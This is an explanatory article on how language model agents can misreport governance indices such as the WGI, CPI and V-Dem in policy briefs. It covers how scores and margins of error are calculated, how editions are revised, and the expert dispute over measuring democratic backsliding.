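# How language model agents report governance indices in policy analysis

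## Policy indices and the agents that report them

A composite index is a single score that combines several indicators or data sources. Governance indices measure how countries are run, such as how corrupt officials are, whether courts and police follow the law, and how free elections are. Nobody can count corruption the way a statistics office counts exports, so the publishers of these indices collect expert judgments and survey answers and combine them into one number per country and year. Aid agencies, credit analysts, journalists and ministries like these numbers because they are short and make countries easy to compare.

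A language model agent, which is a language model that searches, calls tools and drafts text over several steps, can now report a governance score in a policy analysis. Officials already use AI for the kind of work in which these scores appear. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* reported in September 2026 on a survey of governments in 60 economies. It found that 44 percent of governments' internal AI use consisted of individual public servants doing ad hoc tasks such as looking up information or summarizing documents. The number of those summaries that contain a governance score is unknown.

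### Three indices

The World Bank has published the Worldwide Governance Indicators (WGI) since 1999. They cover more than 200 economies and consist of six separate scores: control of corruption, rule of law, regulatory quality, government effectiveness, political stability, and voice and accountability. *The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025) defines control of corruption as capturing perceptions of how far people use public power for private gain, from petty bribes to the capture of the state by elites. The World Bank combines 35 existing sources, 14 surveys of households and firms and 21 expert assessments, using a statistical model that gives more precise sources more weight. It deliberately publishes no overall score, so when a brief quotes "Country A's WGI score", readers can't tell which of the six scores it is.

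The best-documented user of the WGI is the Millennium Challenge Corporation (MCC), a US government aid agency. MCC compares candidate countries on scorecards of 22 third-party indicators, including control of corruption. For most of the agency's history, a country had to clear that indicator to pass. According to PolicyRisk's *MCC Tweaks Country Aid Scorecards* (2025), the rules for fiscal year 2026 let a country clear an alternative instead. The board can still choose a country that fails or reject one that passes, but the Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that the vast majority of the countries it has picked had passed.

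The evidence on credit ratings is weaker. Kelly, Dominello and Paik (2025), in *A Global Trust Index for Sovereign & Sub-Sovereign Assessments*, write that Moody's, S&P and Fitch rely heavily on the WGI, though their paper argues for a replacement. *The Use of Corruption Indicators in Sovereign Ratings* found a strong correlation between the three agencies' ratings and three common corruption indicators, but could not establish with standard statistical techniques that the indicators cause the ratings.

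Transparency International, an anti-corruption organization based in Berlin, publishes the Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI), which journalists and campaigners quote every year. The *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* (2026) scores 182 countries and territories from 0 (highly corrupt) to 100 (very clean). The calculation is simpler than the World Bank's. According to the methodology note, staff put 13 sources on a common scale, average those available for each country (at least three) and round to a whole number. The sources cover only experts' and businesspeople's judgments of the public sector. The CPI leaves out tax fraud, money laundering, corruption inside private companies and citizens' own experience of bribery.

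V-Dem, short for Varieties of Democracy, is a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. It publishes five indices of democracy, each scored from 0 to 1 and based on a different definition of democracy. V-Dem asks researchers and other country specialists to rate specific features of a political system, such as media censorship or election violence. Typically, five or more experts rate each feature. The current release, version 16, has 2025 scores for 179 countries. Political scientists are the main users of V-Dem, but its ratings are also used in both the WGI and the CPI. An agent that cites V-Dem, the WGI and the CPI as separate confirmation of one point is therefore counting some of the same experts more than once.

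### Scores, ranks and editions

A score is a country's value on the index's scale, and a rank is its position when countries are sorted by score. Writers use the two interchangeably, and the invented example below shows why they shouldn't. In the second year, the publisher adds two countries, E and F, and Country B's score falls by two points.

| Country | Score, year 1 | Rank, year 1 | Score, year 2 | Rank, year 2 |
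|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 71 | 1 | 71 | 1 |
| E | not covered | – | 64 | 2 |
| F | not covered | – | 60 | 3 |
| A | 55 | 3 | 55 | 4 |
| B | 56 | 2 | 54 | 5 |
| C | 49 | 4 | 49 | 6 |

Country A's score is 55 in both years, but its rank has fallen from third to fourth because of the two new countries, and it has moved ahead of Country B. A writer could report the same data as "A slides down the corruption table" or "A overtakes B", and either line would probably lead readers to assume that something had changed in Country A. Transparency International's *The ABCs of the CPI* warns that a rank can change merely because the number of countries has changed, so the score is the better guide to a country's level of corruption.

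A WGI value of 60 also means different things depending on the edition. Up to the 2024 edition, the World Bank gave each country a percentile rank from 0 to 100, meaning the share of countries that scored lower. The World Bank's *WDI Quarterly Update* (2026) explains that the 2025 edition replaced this rank with a score, also from 0 to 100, that places each country between two fixed benchmarks, an imaginary worst performer and an imaginary best one.

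A point estimate is the single value that a publisher gives as its best estimate of a country's score. The margin of error is the range around it at a stated level of confidence. For example, V-Dem put the United States at 0.57 on its Liberal Democracy index for 2025, with a range of 0.51 to 0.62 at 68 percent confidence. The World Bank uses 90 percent for the WGI. A higher confidence level gives a wider range from the same data, so a reader can't judge which index is more precise by comparing the widths of their ranges.

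An edition is a particular release of an index, and a new edition may revise the scores of earlier years. For the 2025 WGI edition, the World Bank changed its sources and its model and recalculated every score back to 1996. The year in an edition's name may also differ from the year a score describes. The 2025 edition of the WGI stops at 2024. Scores for 2025 came with the 2026 update, and the World Bank's *What's new in the World Development Indicators, October 2026* (2026) reports that they are now in the bank's general database too. "The 2025 WGI score" could therefore mean a score from the 2025 edition or a score for the year 2025. MCC's scorecards add another year label, since those for fiscal year 2027 use the 2026 update, which largely reflects conditions in 2025. The CPI 2025 came out in February 2026, and Transparency International cautions that it does not yet fully reflect events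 of 2025 in the United States.

### From request to brief

Suppose an official in an aid ministry asks an agent for two pages on whether to move budget support from Country B to Country A, and the draft contains the sentence "Country A has overtaken Country B on control of corruption." To produce and use that sentence, the agent has to interpret the request, recall or retrieve figures, copy them, describe them in words, cite a source and argue from the result. Agents don't always follow this order, and some draft first and look for a citation afterwards. The steps are still worth examining separately because a different error can occur at each.

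Interpretation means choosing an index, a dimension, two countries and two years. "Control of corruption" is a WGI dimension, but an official may use the phrase loosely and have the CPI in mind. An agent that looks up the CPI but keeps the WGI's label has already mislabelled its data. "Overtaken" is a claim about two dates, so checking it takes four numbers, one for each country at each date. An agent that fetches only the latest year can show that A is ahead of B, but not which country was ahead earlier.

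An agent can get the figures by recall, producing them from what the model learned in training, or by retrieval, finding documents or data and placing them in the model's input before it answers. The most exact form of retrieval is a structured query, a database request that names the indicator, country and year. Recall is risky even for a good model because a WGI score that was correct when the model learned it may have changed in the recalculation. Web search can also return outdated figures. Alphacast's *Governance Indicators* (2026), a dataset on a commercial data site, still offered the old percentile ranks, ending in 2023, when the site last updated it in April 2026. If Country A's number comes from there and Country B's from the World Bank, the "overtaking" may only reflect the change of scale.

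Numerical faithfulness means that a reported figure matches its source in value, unit, country, year and edition. An agent can swap two rows of a table or drop a minus sign, and on a scale that runs from about –2.5 to 2.5, a lost minus sign turns a poor score into a good one. It can also copy every digit correctly but attach the wrong label. MCC's *Control of Corruption Indicator* page explains that the agency subtracts the median of a country's income group from the WGI estimate, so that zero marks the middle of the group. For fiscal year 2026, this changed São Tomé and Príncipe's score from 0.36 to 0.93. Both numbers are called "control of corruption", but only 0.36 is the World Bank's. Publishers also make mistakes, which a faithful agent would repeat. For example, the press release for the CPI 2025 covers 182 countries but gives the number scoring below 50 as 122 "out of 180".

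The agent then has to put the figures into words. Suppose it has the right ones from the table above, 55 for Country A and 54 for Country B, each with a margin of error of six points either way. Country A's range is 49 to 61 and Country B's is 48 to 60. The World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the WGI gives the rule of thumb that if two ranges overlap, the difference is not statistically significant and probably doesn't matter in practice either. By that rule, the agent should report that the two countries are too close to separate, not that one has overtaken the other. In the 2024 data, the ranges overlapped for roughly 40 percent of country pairs, and for those pairs the WGI can't support a claim that one country is ahead.

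Citation support means that the cited page contains the claim attached to it, so a citation can fail even when the claim is correct. A link to the WGI home page leads to a description of the project, where the reader still has to search for Country A. A link to a data page may support the claim at first but not after the next edition, because the numbers change while the address stays the same. The World Bank's *What are the WGI?* addresses this by recommending a citation format that includes the revision and the date of access. An agent that cites only "World Bank" omits the two details that a checker would need most.

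Finally, the draft might use the score to argue for a policy: "This shows that Country A's new anti-corruption agency is working, and the ministry should shift its support." The score doesn't show this. Jiang and colleagues state that the WGI are not designed to evaluate specific reforms within a country, and they recommend more detailed, country-specific evidence for that. Overweighting means letting a score influence a conclusion more than its precision and relevance justify. Here it would mean basing a budget decision on a one-point gap.

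### False figures and misleading ones

These errors fall into two groups that need different remedies. In the first, the figure is false, as when the draft gives Country A a 65 but the source has 55, or puts a 2023 score under the heading 2025. Anyone with the right edition of the index can find the mistake by comparing it with the draft, and so can a fairly simple program.

Suppose a draft gives the scores as 55 and 54, names the correct edition and links to the correct page, but says that Country A has overtaken Country B. Both numbers match the source, yet the sentence suggests that Country A has become cleaner, when its score hasn't changed and the gap is well within the margin of error. A brief could make a similar mistake with a real country by correctly quoting Switzerland's score of 80 in the 2025 CPI and treating it as proof that Switzerland has little to do with corruption. Transparency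 International warns against this inference because several top scorers help to launder corrupt money from elsewhere, which the CPI doesn't measure. To catch such errors, a human or automated checker has to know what the index covers and read the sentence around the number. They are harder to catch than miscopied figures, and an accuracy percentage for copied figures doesn't measure them.

### Direct and indirect evidence

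The evidence on the indices comes directly from their publishers, who document the scales, revisions and margins of error in detail. The examples above with real figures come from those documents. The evidence on agents is mostly indirect and comes from research on related tasks. The International Monetary Fund tested how accurately models report official statistics. Other studies have compared models' country ratings with experts' ratings, examined what happens to caveats when models summarize research, and checked whether cited pages support the claims attached to them. No study appears to have followed a governance score through all six steps, from the official's request to the finished argument, and counted the errors at each step.

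Some of these findings should carry over well, because copying a number from a table is much the same task whether it is a growth rate or a corruption score, and a dead link is the same error in either case. Findings about omitted caveats carry over less safely. A research paper usually states its caveats in the text being summarized, but the margin of error for a WGI score is in separate columns of a dataset, so an agent that requests only the point estimate never receives the margin. Results on summaries could therefore understate how often briefs omit the margin, although this is an inference and no one has measured it.

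## How a governance score and its margin of error are calculated

One statistical model produces both a WGI score and its margin of error. It assumes each source's reading contains some error and combines the readings into a best estimate with a range of likely values around it. The World Bank revised the model in December 2025 and runs it separately for each of the six dimensions.

### From ratings to an estimate

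The World Bank begins with more than 400 survey questions and expert ratings and puts each on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means better governance. An answer of 2 on a scale from 1 to 4 becomes (2 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.33. The Bank then averages all the questions that one source asks about one dimension. The World Economic Forum's survey of executives has seven questions on corruption and the PRS Group's country risk guide has one, but each supplies one number, so that a source can't gain influence just by asking more questions.

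These readings still aren't comparable, because one source may place most countries between 0.6 and 1 while another uses the whole scale. Jiang and colleagues deal with this through an equation for how each reading comes about:

y(c,k,t) = α(k) + β(k) × (g(c,t) + ε(c,k,t))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c, k, t | the country, the source and the year |
| y(c,k,t) | the reading that source k gives country c in year t, from 0 to 1 |
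| g(c,t) | the country's actual level of governance, which nobody observes |
| α(k) | the reading that source k would give, apart from error, to a country whose g is zero |
| β(k) | how much the source's reading rises when g rises by one unit |
| ε(c,k,t) | the source's error about that country in that year, in the same units as g |
| σ²(k) | the variance of the source's errors, which is larger for a less precise source |
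| μ(t) | the average of g across all countries in year t |
| w(k) | the weight of source k in the estimate |

The model assumes that g follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) across countries, with mean μ(t) and a variance of 1. One unit of g is therefore one standard deviation, and nearly all countries fall between about –2.5 and 2.5. The errors also follow a normal distribution, with a mean of zero. They include both mistakes and any mismatch between what a source measures and the broader concept. For example, a survey about bribery among elected politicians gives an incomplete picture of corruption even if every answer is accurate.

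Suppose one source has an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.2, and it gives Country A a reading of 0.60. Solving the equation for g gives (0.60 − 0.50)/0.20 = 0.50, which still includes the error. A source that tends to give higher readings, with an α of 0.8 and a β of 0.1, gives the same country 0.85, which converts to (0.85 − 0.80)/0.10 = 0.50. The two readings therefore imply the same level of governance.

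The estimate is then a weighted sum of the converted readings:

estimate = μ(t) + Σ w(k) × (y(c,k,t) − α(k) − β(k) × μ(t)) / β(k)

w(k) = (1/σ²(k)) / (1 + Σ 1/σ²(j))

Σ means the sum over all the sources that cover this country, and j in the second line runs through those sources. A source's precision is 1/σ², so a source with an error variance of 0.25 has a precision of 4 and gets four times the weight of a source with an error variance of 1.

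In this section's invented example, the world average μ(t) is zero and five sources cover Country A, each with an error variance of 0.5. Each source therefore has a precision of 2 and a weight of 2/(1 + 10), or about 0.18. If the converted readings are 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.80, their sum is 2.20, so the estimate is 2.20 × 2/11 = 0.40.

A plain average of the five readings would be 0.44. The estimate is lower because the five weights add up to only 10/11, and the remaining 1/11 goes to the world average. That remainder comes from the 1 in the denominator, which represents the model's starting assumption, before any readings, that a country is probably not far from average. With fewer sources, the estimate moves closer to the world average. Two sources that also averaged 0.44 would give an estimate of 0.35. An above-average country can therefore lose points because a source stopped covering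 it, even if no rater changed its assessment. According to the World Bank, small short-term movements typically reflect both new ratings and changes in the set of sources.

The World Bank estimates a source's precision from its agreement with other sources, because there is no true value of corruption to check it against. For sources with global coverage, the annex to the methodology paper derives the error variance from λ, the source's correlation with the pattern common to all of them. Its formulas reduce to σ² = 1/λ² − 1. A correlation of 0.82 gives the error variance of 0.5 used above. A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.23 and one of 0.7 gives 1.04, so the source with the higher correlation gets more than four times the weight. For regional sources such as Afrobarometer, which surveys only African countries, the World Bank compares the readings with an estimate built from the global sources.

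The weakness of this method is that the model treats sources that share a mistake as precise, because they agree with each other. The choice of weights seems to matter less. Jiang and colleagues recalculated the 2024 scores with equal weights and got correlations of at least 0.97 with the published ones. On a scale with a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.97 still allows a typical difference of about 0.24 between the two versions of a country's score.

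### The margin of error

The standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to lie from the quantity it estimates. In the WGI model, it is the standard deviation of g once the readings are known, and it has a short formula:

standard error = 1 / √(1 + Σ 1/σ²(k))

Country A's standard error is 1/√11, or about 0.30. The 90 percent margin of error is 1.64 times the standard error, so A's estimate is 0.40 plus or minus 0.49, a range of –0.09 to 0.89. If the model's assumptions hold, A's actual level of governance has a 90 percent probability of being in that range, and 0.40 is the most likely value.

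| Sources, each with error variance 0.5 | Standard error | 90 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | ±0.95 |
| 2 | 0.45 | ±0.73 |
| 5 | 0.30 | ±0.49 |
| 9 | 0.23 | ±0.38 |

The invented variance of 0.5 is reasonable because it makes the margin of error for one source about twice the margin for five, the same ratio the World Bank gives for the real index. A typical country has about nine sources.

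The formula doesn't use the sources' readings for a country, so two countries with the same five sources get the same standard error, even if those sources agree closely about one country and contradict each other about the other. According to the World Bank's FAQ, margins are smaller when sources align and larger when they diverge. Under the published formula, only agreement across all countries has this effect, because it determines σ². An agent that relied on the FAQ might write that a wide margin shows that experts disagree about Country A, when the more likely reason is that few sources cover it.

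The formula doesn't include the age of a reading either. When a source publishes only every few years, the World Bank carries its last reading forward, and the model gives it the same weight as a new one. Without the carried-forward readings, the standard errors for 2024 would be 3.0 percent larger for control of corruption and 7.6 percent larger for voice and accountability.

The formula also depends on the assumption that the errors of different sources are unrelated. This is doubtful for expert ratings, since experts may read the same news reports and one another's work. If sources do share errors, the published margins are too narrow. For example, if the errors of Country A's five sources had a correlation of 0.3 with each other, the margin should be about 0.7 instead of 0.49. The index's makers already know about this problem. Kaufmann and Kraay's 2024 methodology paper, which describes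 the previous version of the model, updated an earlier analysis of correlated perception errors.

### Conversion to a 0–100 scale

To fix the ends of the 0–100 scale, the World Bank runs its imaginary best and worst performers through the model. The best receives the highest possible reading from every globally representative source and the worst receives the lowest. Every other estimate is then placed between theirs:

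score = 100 × (estimate − worst) / (best − worst)

If the worst case were –3 and the best case 3, Country A's estimate of 0.40 would become 100 × 3.40/6, or 56.7. The same conversion applies to both ends of the range, so A's margin would be 8.2 points in each direction. If a converted range extends beyond 0 or 100, the World Bank cuts it off at that limit.

The conversion leaves a score's precision unchanged, but it can lead an agent to mix up units. The World Bank publishes a standard error for the estimate and a range for the 0–100 score. An agent that takes the 0–100 score but calculates the margin from the estimate's standard error would report 56.7 plus or minus 0.49, which makes the score look almost 17 times as precise as it is.

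Each dimension also has its own two end points, so the same score can mean different things in different dimensions. In Jiang and colleagues' results, a score of 55 is below the global average for political stability, which is in the low to mid 60s, but above the average for control of corruption, which is at or slightly below 50.

### Comparing two countries

Country B also has five sources with an error variance of 0.5, and its estimate is 0.10. Country A leads by 0.30. Both estimates contain error, so the standard error of the difference is larger than either country's. If the errors are independent, it is √(0.30² + 0.30²), or about 0.43. The lead is then 0.70 standard errors, and the normal distribution gives a 76 percent chance that A's governance is better. A brief could fairly say that A is probably ahead, but there is a one-in-four chance that B is.

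There are two common ways to decide whether such a gap is statistically significant. The World Bank's rule of thumb is to check whether the two countries' ranges overlap. Here, the ranges separate only if the gap exceeds the sum of the margins, which is 0.99 (each margin rounds to 0.49). The other way is to test the difference directly at the same 90 percent level, which requires a gap of 0.70, or 1.64 times the difference's standard error of 0.43.

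The overlap rule is stricter because it adds the two margins together, as if A's estimate were as far too high as its range allows and B's were as far too low. Both are unlikely to happen at once, so the direct test combines the margins by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a smaller total. When two countries have equal margins, requiring that their ranges not overlap amounts to testing the difference at about the 98 percent confidence level. A gap of 0.80 would therefore be significant on a direct test at 90 percent, although the ranges overlap.

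The overlap rule therefore supports a conclusion only when the ranges don't overlap. In that case, the difference would also pass the direct test, and an agent can safely report that one country is ahead. If the ranges overlap, the difference may or may not pass the direct test, and it would be wrong to conclude that the countries perform equally well. Country A's lead of 0.30 fails both tests, so the choice of test doesn't matter here.

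The 76 percent figure also assumes that the two countries' errors are independent. If the same five sources cover both countries and one source scores the whole region too low, its error lowers both estimates and partly cancels out when one estimate is subtracted from the other. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two countries' errors, the chance that A is ahead would rise to 84 percent and the gap needed for significance would fall to 0.49. The published standard errors aren't enough to make this correction.

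### How many differences are significant

In 2024, more than 60 percent of country pairs had ranges that didn't overlap, but the share depends on the dimension. Jiang and colleagues report shares from 55 percent for political stability to 69 percent for voice and accountability and rule of law. These shares include pairs that are easy to tell apart without an index, such as a stable democracy and a country at war. Policy briefs more often compare neighbors or candidates for the same aid program, which tend to have closer scores, so the share of these pairs whose ranges don't overlap is probably lower.

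Changes within a country are much harder to establish. Every country's point estimates changed between 2004 and 2024. Across the six dimensions, 54 percent of scores rose and 46 percent fell. If a change counts only when the 2004 and 2024 ranges don't overlap, about 7 percent rose and 6 percent fell. The table compares the declines found by each method.

| Dimension | Score fell, by point estimates | Score fell, ranges don't overlap |
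|---|---|---|
| Voice and accountability | 51.7% | about 12% |
| Rule of law | 53.2% | about 8% |
| Government effectiveness | 34.7% | about 0.5% |
| All six together | 46.0% | about 6% |

An agent that looked only at point estimates could write that government effectiveness has declined in a third of the world's countries since 2004. If it used the margin-of-error ranges, it would find a decline in roughly one country. For control of corruption, 51 percent of the point estimates rose and 49 percent fell, which is about what random movement would produce.

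Chance probably doesn't explain most of the significant changes. If no country had changed, only about 2 percent of comparisons would pass a test this strict, but 13 percent did. The true share of changes may well be higher than 13 percent, because an error that a source repeats in both years largely cancels out when the years are compared, and the overlap rule doesn't account for that. The World Bank considers most changes over a single year too small to be meaningful. These shares come from the 2025 edition, not the 2026 update.

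### Why old scores changed

When the World Bank recalculated the WGI for the 2025 edition, a country's 2010 score could change for two reasons, even though the ratings from 2010 stayed the same.

The World Bank changed which ratings it uses and which of the six dimensions they count toward. It added three household surveys (the Arab Barometer, the Asian Barometer and the Eurobarometer) and dropped three other sources, two of them because a single government produces them. It also removed 27 politically linked indicators and moved others between dimensions. A single rating can now count toward two dimensions. The World Bank applied these changes to past years too.

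The other reason is that the model changed. In the old version, α, β and σ² could differ from year to year, and the average of g across countries was zero every year by definition. If every country had become less corrupt by the same amount, no country's score would have moved. The revised version keeps α, β and σ² constant for each source and estimates them from all the data from 1996 to 2024, so ratings from 2024 now affect the score for 2010. The average of g is zero only over the whole period, so it can change from year to year. The World Bank expects to keep the constants fixed until the next major update, which should make future revisions of old scores smaller.

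Annex 2 of Jiang and colleagues' paper compares old and new estimates for 2023, the latest year that both versions cover. It uses the scale from –2.5 to 2.5, because the old method had no 0–100 score based on fixed benchmarks. It splits each country's difference into a part due to the ratings and a part due to the model. The ratings explain most of the difference in five dimensions, including control of corruption. The model matters more for regulatory quality, probably because that dimension shows the strongest worldwide improvement, which the old version could not show.

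The annex plots the size of these differences country by country, but its text gives no average or maximum. A correlation of 0.99 reported elsewhere in the paper measures only how much removing the political indicators changed two dimensions, though it would be easy to misquote as the agreement between the old and new editions. To find how far a country moved, a user has to subtract one edition's estimate from the other's. To find out why it moved, they can run the code in the World Bank's *Reproducibility package for The Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2026).

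Even a small revision can reverse a trend if an agent mixes editions. Suppose the old edition gives Country A a score of 0.25 for 2023, and the new edition gives it 0.35 for 2023 and 0.33 for 2024. An agent that recalls the old 2023 score and looks up the new 2024 score will report an improvement of 0.08, while the new edition shows a decline of 0.02. Both scores the agent used were published, so a reader can only spot the error by knowing that they come from different editions.

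### How the CPI differs

A country's CPI score is the simple average of its rescaled source ratings, calculated without a model of hidden governance levels. Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index Technical Methodology Note* describes how staff rescale each rating. They subtract the source's average in a baseline year, divide by its standard deviation in that year, multiply by 20 and add 45, then limit the result to the range 0 to 100. The average doesn't give more weight to precise sources or pull scores toward the world average.

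The standard error comes from how much the sources disagree about the country in question:

standard error = √((N − n)/(N − 1)) × s/√n

N is the total number of sources in the index (currently 13), n is the number that cover the country, and s is the standard deviation of the country's scores across those sources. A country with five sources at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 has a score of 50, an s of 7.9 and a standard error of 2.9, which gives a 90 percent margin of 4.7 points. If the five sources were at 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, the score would still be 50 but the margin would double to 9.5. The WGI formula would give these two countries the same margin. A wide margin in the CPI therefore indicates that the sources disagree about the country, while in the WGI it mostly indicates that few sources cover it.

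Transparency International added the square root at the start of the formula in the 2018 edition. It narrows the margin as more sources rate the country. With 10 of the 13 sources it halves the standard error, and with all 13 it would reduce it to zero, however much they disagreed. The correction makes sense for estimating how much the score might change if the remaining sources also rated the country. Most readers want to know how far the score might be from the actual level of corruption. The correction doesn't help with that, because a country whose sources all make the same mistake would get a narrow margin.

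To test whether a score has changed over time, Transparency International divides the difference between two scores by the typical spread of the sources, then calculates a 90 percent interval for the result and checks whether it includes zero. If the country with a margin of 4.7 points had the same five-source spread in both years, its score would have to move by about nine points to count as significant. On its page for general readers, Transparency International instead describes a significant change as one that shows up in a majority of the underlying sources. A change could meet one description but not the other, so it is safer for an agent to use the "significant" label in the published results table than to work out significance from either description.

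The Corruption Perceptions Index (CPI) reuses some of its data from one year to the next. Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025 Short Methodology Note* lists three sources that the previous edition had already used, including the African Development Bank's ratings for 2023. If a country's CPI score depends on these sources and doesn't change, that is partly because the data are the same.

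The CPI also has a shorter comparable series than the WGI. Transparency International introduced its present scale in 2012, and only scores from then onwards can be compared. Its website still lists every edition back to 1995, so an agent can easily find a 2008 score and draw a trend line that the publisher rules out. In 2024, the World Economic Forum changed how it combines its survey answers, and Transparency International had to recalculate the baseline. The organization says that this left country scores comparable but affected comparisons of the individual sources.

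### How V-Dem handles disagreement among experts

V-Dem works with individual experts' answers, so its model has to correct for differences in how strictly they rate, a problem the WGI and the CPI mostly leave to their sources. Experts choose from a few ordered categories, such as five levels of media censorship. Two experts may see a situation the same way, yet a strict one chooses the second level and a lenient one the third. V-Dem uses a Bayesian item response model, a type also common in educational testing, to estimate each expert's reliability and cut-off points between categories together with the countries' scores. This is possible because some experts rate several countries and many also rate the same short descriptions of invented countries, which shows how their strictness differs.

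The result for each country and year is a distribution of plausible values. V-Dem publishes a central value and a range, and it carries the uncertainty about individual features through to the indices built from them. When the World Bank uses V-Dem's corruption index as a source, it does not use this range, because the WGI equation takes a single number from each source and assumes the same error variance for every country.

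V-Dem's 68 percent ranges extend about one standard deviation on either side of the estimate. Its range for the United States in 2025, 0.51 to 0.62, would widen to roughly 0.48 to 0.66 at the 90 percent level that the WGI and the CPI use, if the distribution is close to normal.

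## Disputes over what the indices measure

A margin of error covers only the errors that its underlying model allows for. The WGI's margin assumes that the World Bank has defined each dimension sensibly, that the sources measure it, and that their errors are independent and average out to zero. If an assumption is wrong, the margin doesn't get wider. Suppose again that Country A has five sources and an estimate of 0.40 plus or minus 0.49. If all five scored it 0.3 too high because their experts had read the same flattering news coverage, the estimate without that shared error would be 0.13, but the published margin would still be 0.49.

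Shared errors matter even more for averages across many countries. V-Dem's range for the United States implies a standard error of about 0.055. If every country had that standard error and the errors were independent, the average of 179 countries would have a standard error of 0.004. But if all the experts became stricter and scored every country 0.02 lower, the average would also fall by 0.02, which is five times its standard error. Political scientists have argued since 2024 about whether something like this has happened.

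### The dispute over democratic backsliding

Democratic backsliding means that a government weakens the institutions that keep a country democratic. V-Dem's 2023 annual report described it as a global trend and said that the level of democracy enjoyed by the average person in 2022 had fallen back to its 1986 level. Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), questioned the evidence for this trend because it came mostly from expert judgment. They instead used facts that require little judgment, such as whether the ruling party lost an election.

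Little and Meng reasoned that if leaders around the world were undermining democracy, ruling parties should be winning more often and by larger margins. They found instead that ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and that winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, fallen. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times. They tried to evade it in 60 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. The number of journalists in jail rose, while the number murdered fell. Little and Meng also averaged 12 indicators into an "objective index", which in 2020 was almost as high as it had ever been, but the average scores from V-Dem and from Freedom House, a US organization that rates political freedom, had declined modestly.

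Their main explanation is a bias that changes over time. V-Dem's model corrects for experts who are always strict or always lenient, but it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same from year to year. If news about backsliding makes all of them stricter, the model treats the lower ratings as a real decline:

change in average score = real change + change in the experts' shared bias

As evidence, Little and Meng show that media and academic attention to backsliding has grown much faster than expert scores have fallen. This is only suggestive, because reporters also write more about backsliding when there is more of it. They conclude that the evidence is too weak to show a major global decline, not that democracy is stable.

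In *Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety* (2024), Treisman suggests why people might be too pessimistic about democracy. Coups and stolen elections are easy to picture, so people overestimate how likely they are. People notice warning signs, such as a politician attacking the press, and forget how many democracies have survived them. Bad news also gets more attention than good news. Treisman says he has no evidence that these biases cause today's anxiety, and he writes mainly about journalists, scholars and the public. His argument makes it more plausible that V-Dem's experts are biased, but it doesn't show that they are.

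Knutsen, Marquardt and eight colleagues, including V-Dem's director, defended the expert ratings in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024). They argued that Little and Meng had examined the wrong evidence, because today's would-be autocrats rarely stuff ballot boxes and instead keep holding elections while putting pressure on the press, the courts and civil society. V-Dem's data fit this account, since ratings of censorship, free expression and the repression of civil society are among those that fall most often, and ratings of elections fall least often.

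Little and Meng anticipated this objection. Leaders weaken the press and the courts to stay in power, so if these methods worked, ruling parties should lose less often. One possible answer is that these leaders have also governed worse, so their lost popularity cancels out their unfair advantage. Little and Meng mention this possibility but know of no evidence for it.

Knutsen and colleagues also tested for the bias directly. If experts had become more pessimistic in general, scores should have fallen nearly everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 only 32 countries clearly declined on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index, while 11 improved and more than 100 showed no clear change. Pessimistic experts might also lower their earlier ratings, but in 2019 or later fewer than 1.4 percent of experts changed any earlier rating, and their changes didn't lean toward pessimism.

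These results make a large, uniform bias unlikely, but a smaller or uneven one could still exist. Coverage might make experts stricter mainly about countries in the news, and an expert can judge new events more harshly without revising old ratings. Knutsen and colleagues concede that if all the experts on a country became stricter at the same time, V-Dem's model probably couldn't correct for it. Since 2020, V-Dem has also asked new experts to rate selected earlier years, back to 1900, so that they judge recent events against a longer history.

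Their criticism of the objective index is stronger. It gives China a perfect score of 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, including 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Only four of the 12 indicators had data for China, and a one-party state could get full marks on all four, for example by having term limits in its constitution. Turkey got its highest score in 1980, the year of a military coup. Little and Meng had warned against using the index to rate individual countries, but missing data can distort a global trend too. At least a quarter of the indicators were missing in 43 percent of country-years. Knutsen and colleagues found that data were more often missing where democracy was declining. But they used V-Dem's scores to identify those declines, so this finding won't persuade anyone who distrusts V-Dem.

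*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024) took a third approach, using observable facts to predict the scores of three established democracy indices. Its results fell between the two positions. It found that backsliding began later and was milder than in some of the original indices, with at most a modest decline in the average level of democracy. That is probably the safest description of the global trend up to the early 2020s.

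The dispute matters much less for individual countries. In their closing reply, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2024) wrote that everyone involved agrees that backsliding is happening in at least some countries. In their original article, they named Hungary and Venezuela as examples. An agent would be misrepresenting their work if it cited them to cast doubt on Hungary's decline.

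### What the World Bank removed from the WGI

The 2025 revision of the WGI raises the question of which political rights belong in a measure of governance. The World Bank removed 27 politically linked indicators. Fifteen covered freedom of association and assembly, such as whether workers can form trade unions and whether the government harasses civil society groups. Nine covered general political culture, including satisfaction with democracy. These 24 had counted toward voice and accountability. The other three covered international conflict and had counted toward political stability.

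The World Bank kept a political indicator only if research had linked its subject to economic or development outcomes. It kept press freedom because studies associate it with lower corruption and other benefits. Jiang and colleagues judged the evidence on freedom of association too limited and too dependent on local context. One study linked stronger association rights to more new businesses, while another found that the density of associations had little direct effect on growth. They considered the questions on political culture too vague. International conflict has well-documented economic costs, but they removed it because a government often can't control whether it faces conflict.

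One objection to this test is that freedom of association may be part of accountability whether or not it makes a country richer. V-Dem treats it as one of the five components of electoral democracy, and V-Dem's association index is among the indicators the World Bank dropped. The test could also mislead economists who use the WGI to study growth. If the World Bank selects indicators because they are linked to development, some of the relationship these economists find between governance and growth may come from the selection.

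An outside committee advised the World Bank on the revision, but the WGI team reviewed the political indicators itself. Jiang and colleagues caution that committee members don't necessarily endorse every choice. According to the World Bank's *Workshop on Data Sources for WGI* (2025), four of the first 11 members worked for the World Bank. Three others came from Afrobarometer, Gallup and V-Dem, which all supply data to the WGI. These three members know the data well, but their organizations have an interest in which sources the WGI uses.

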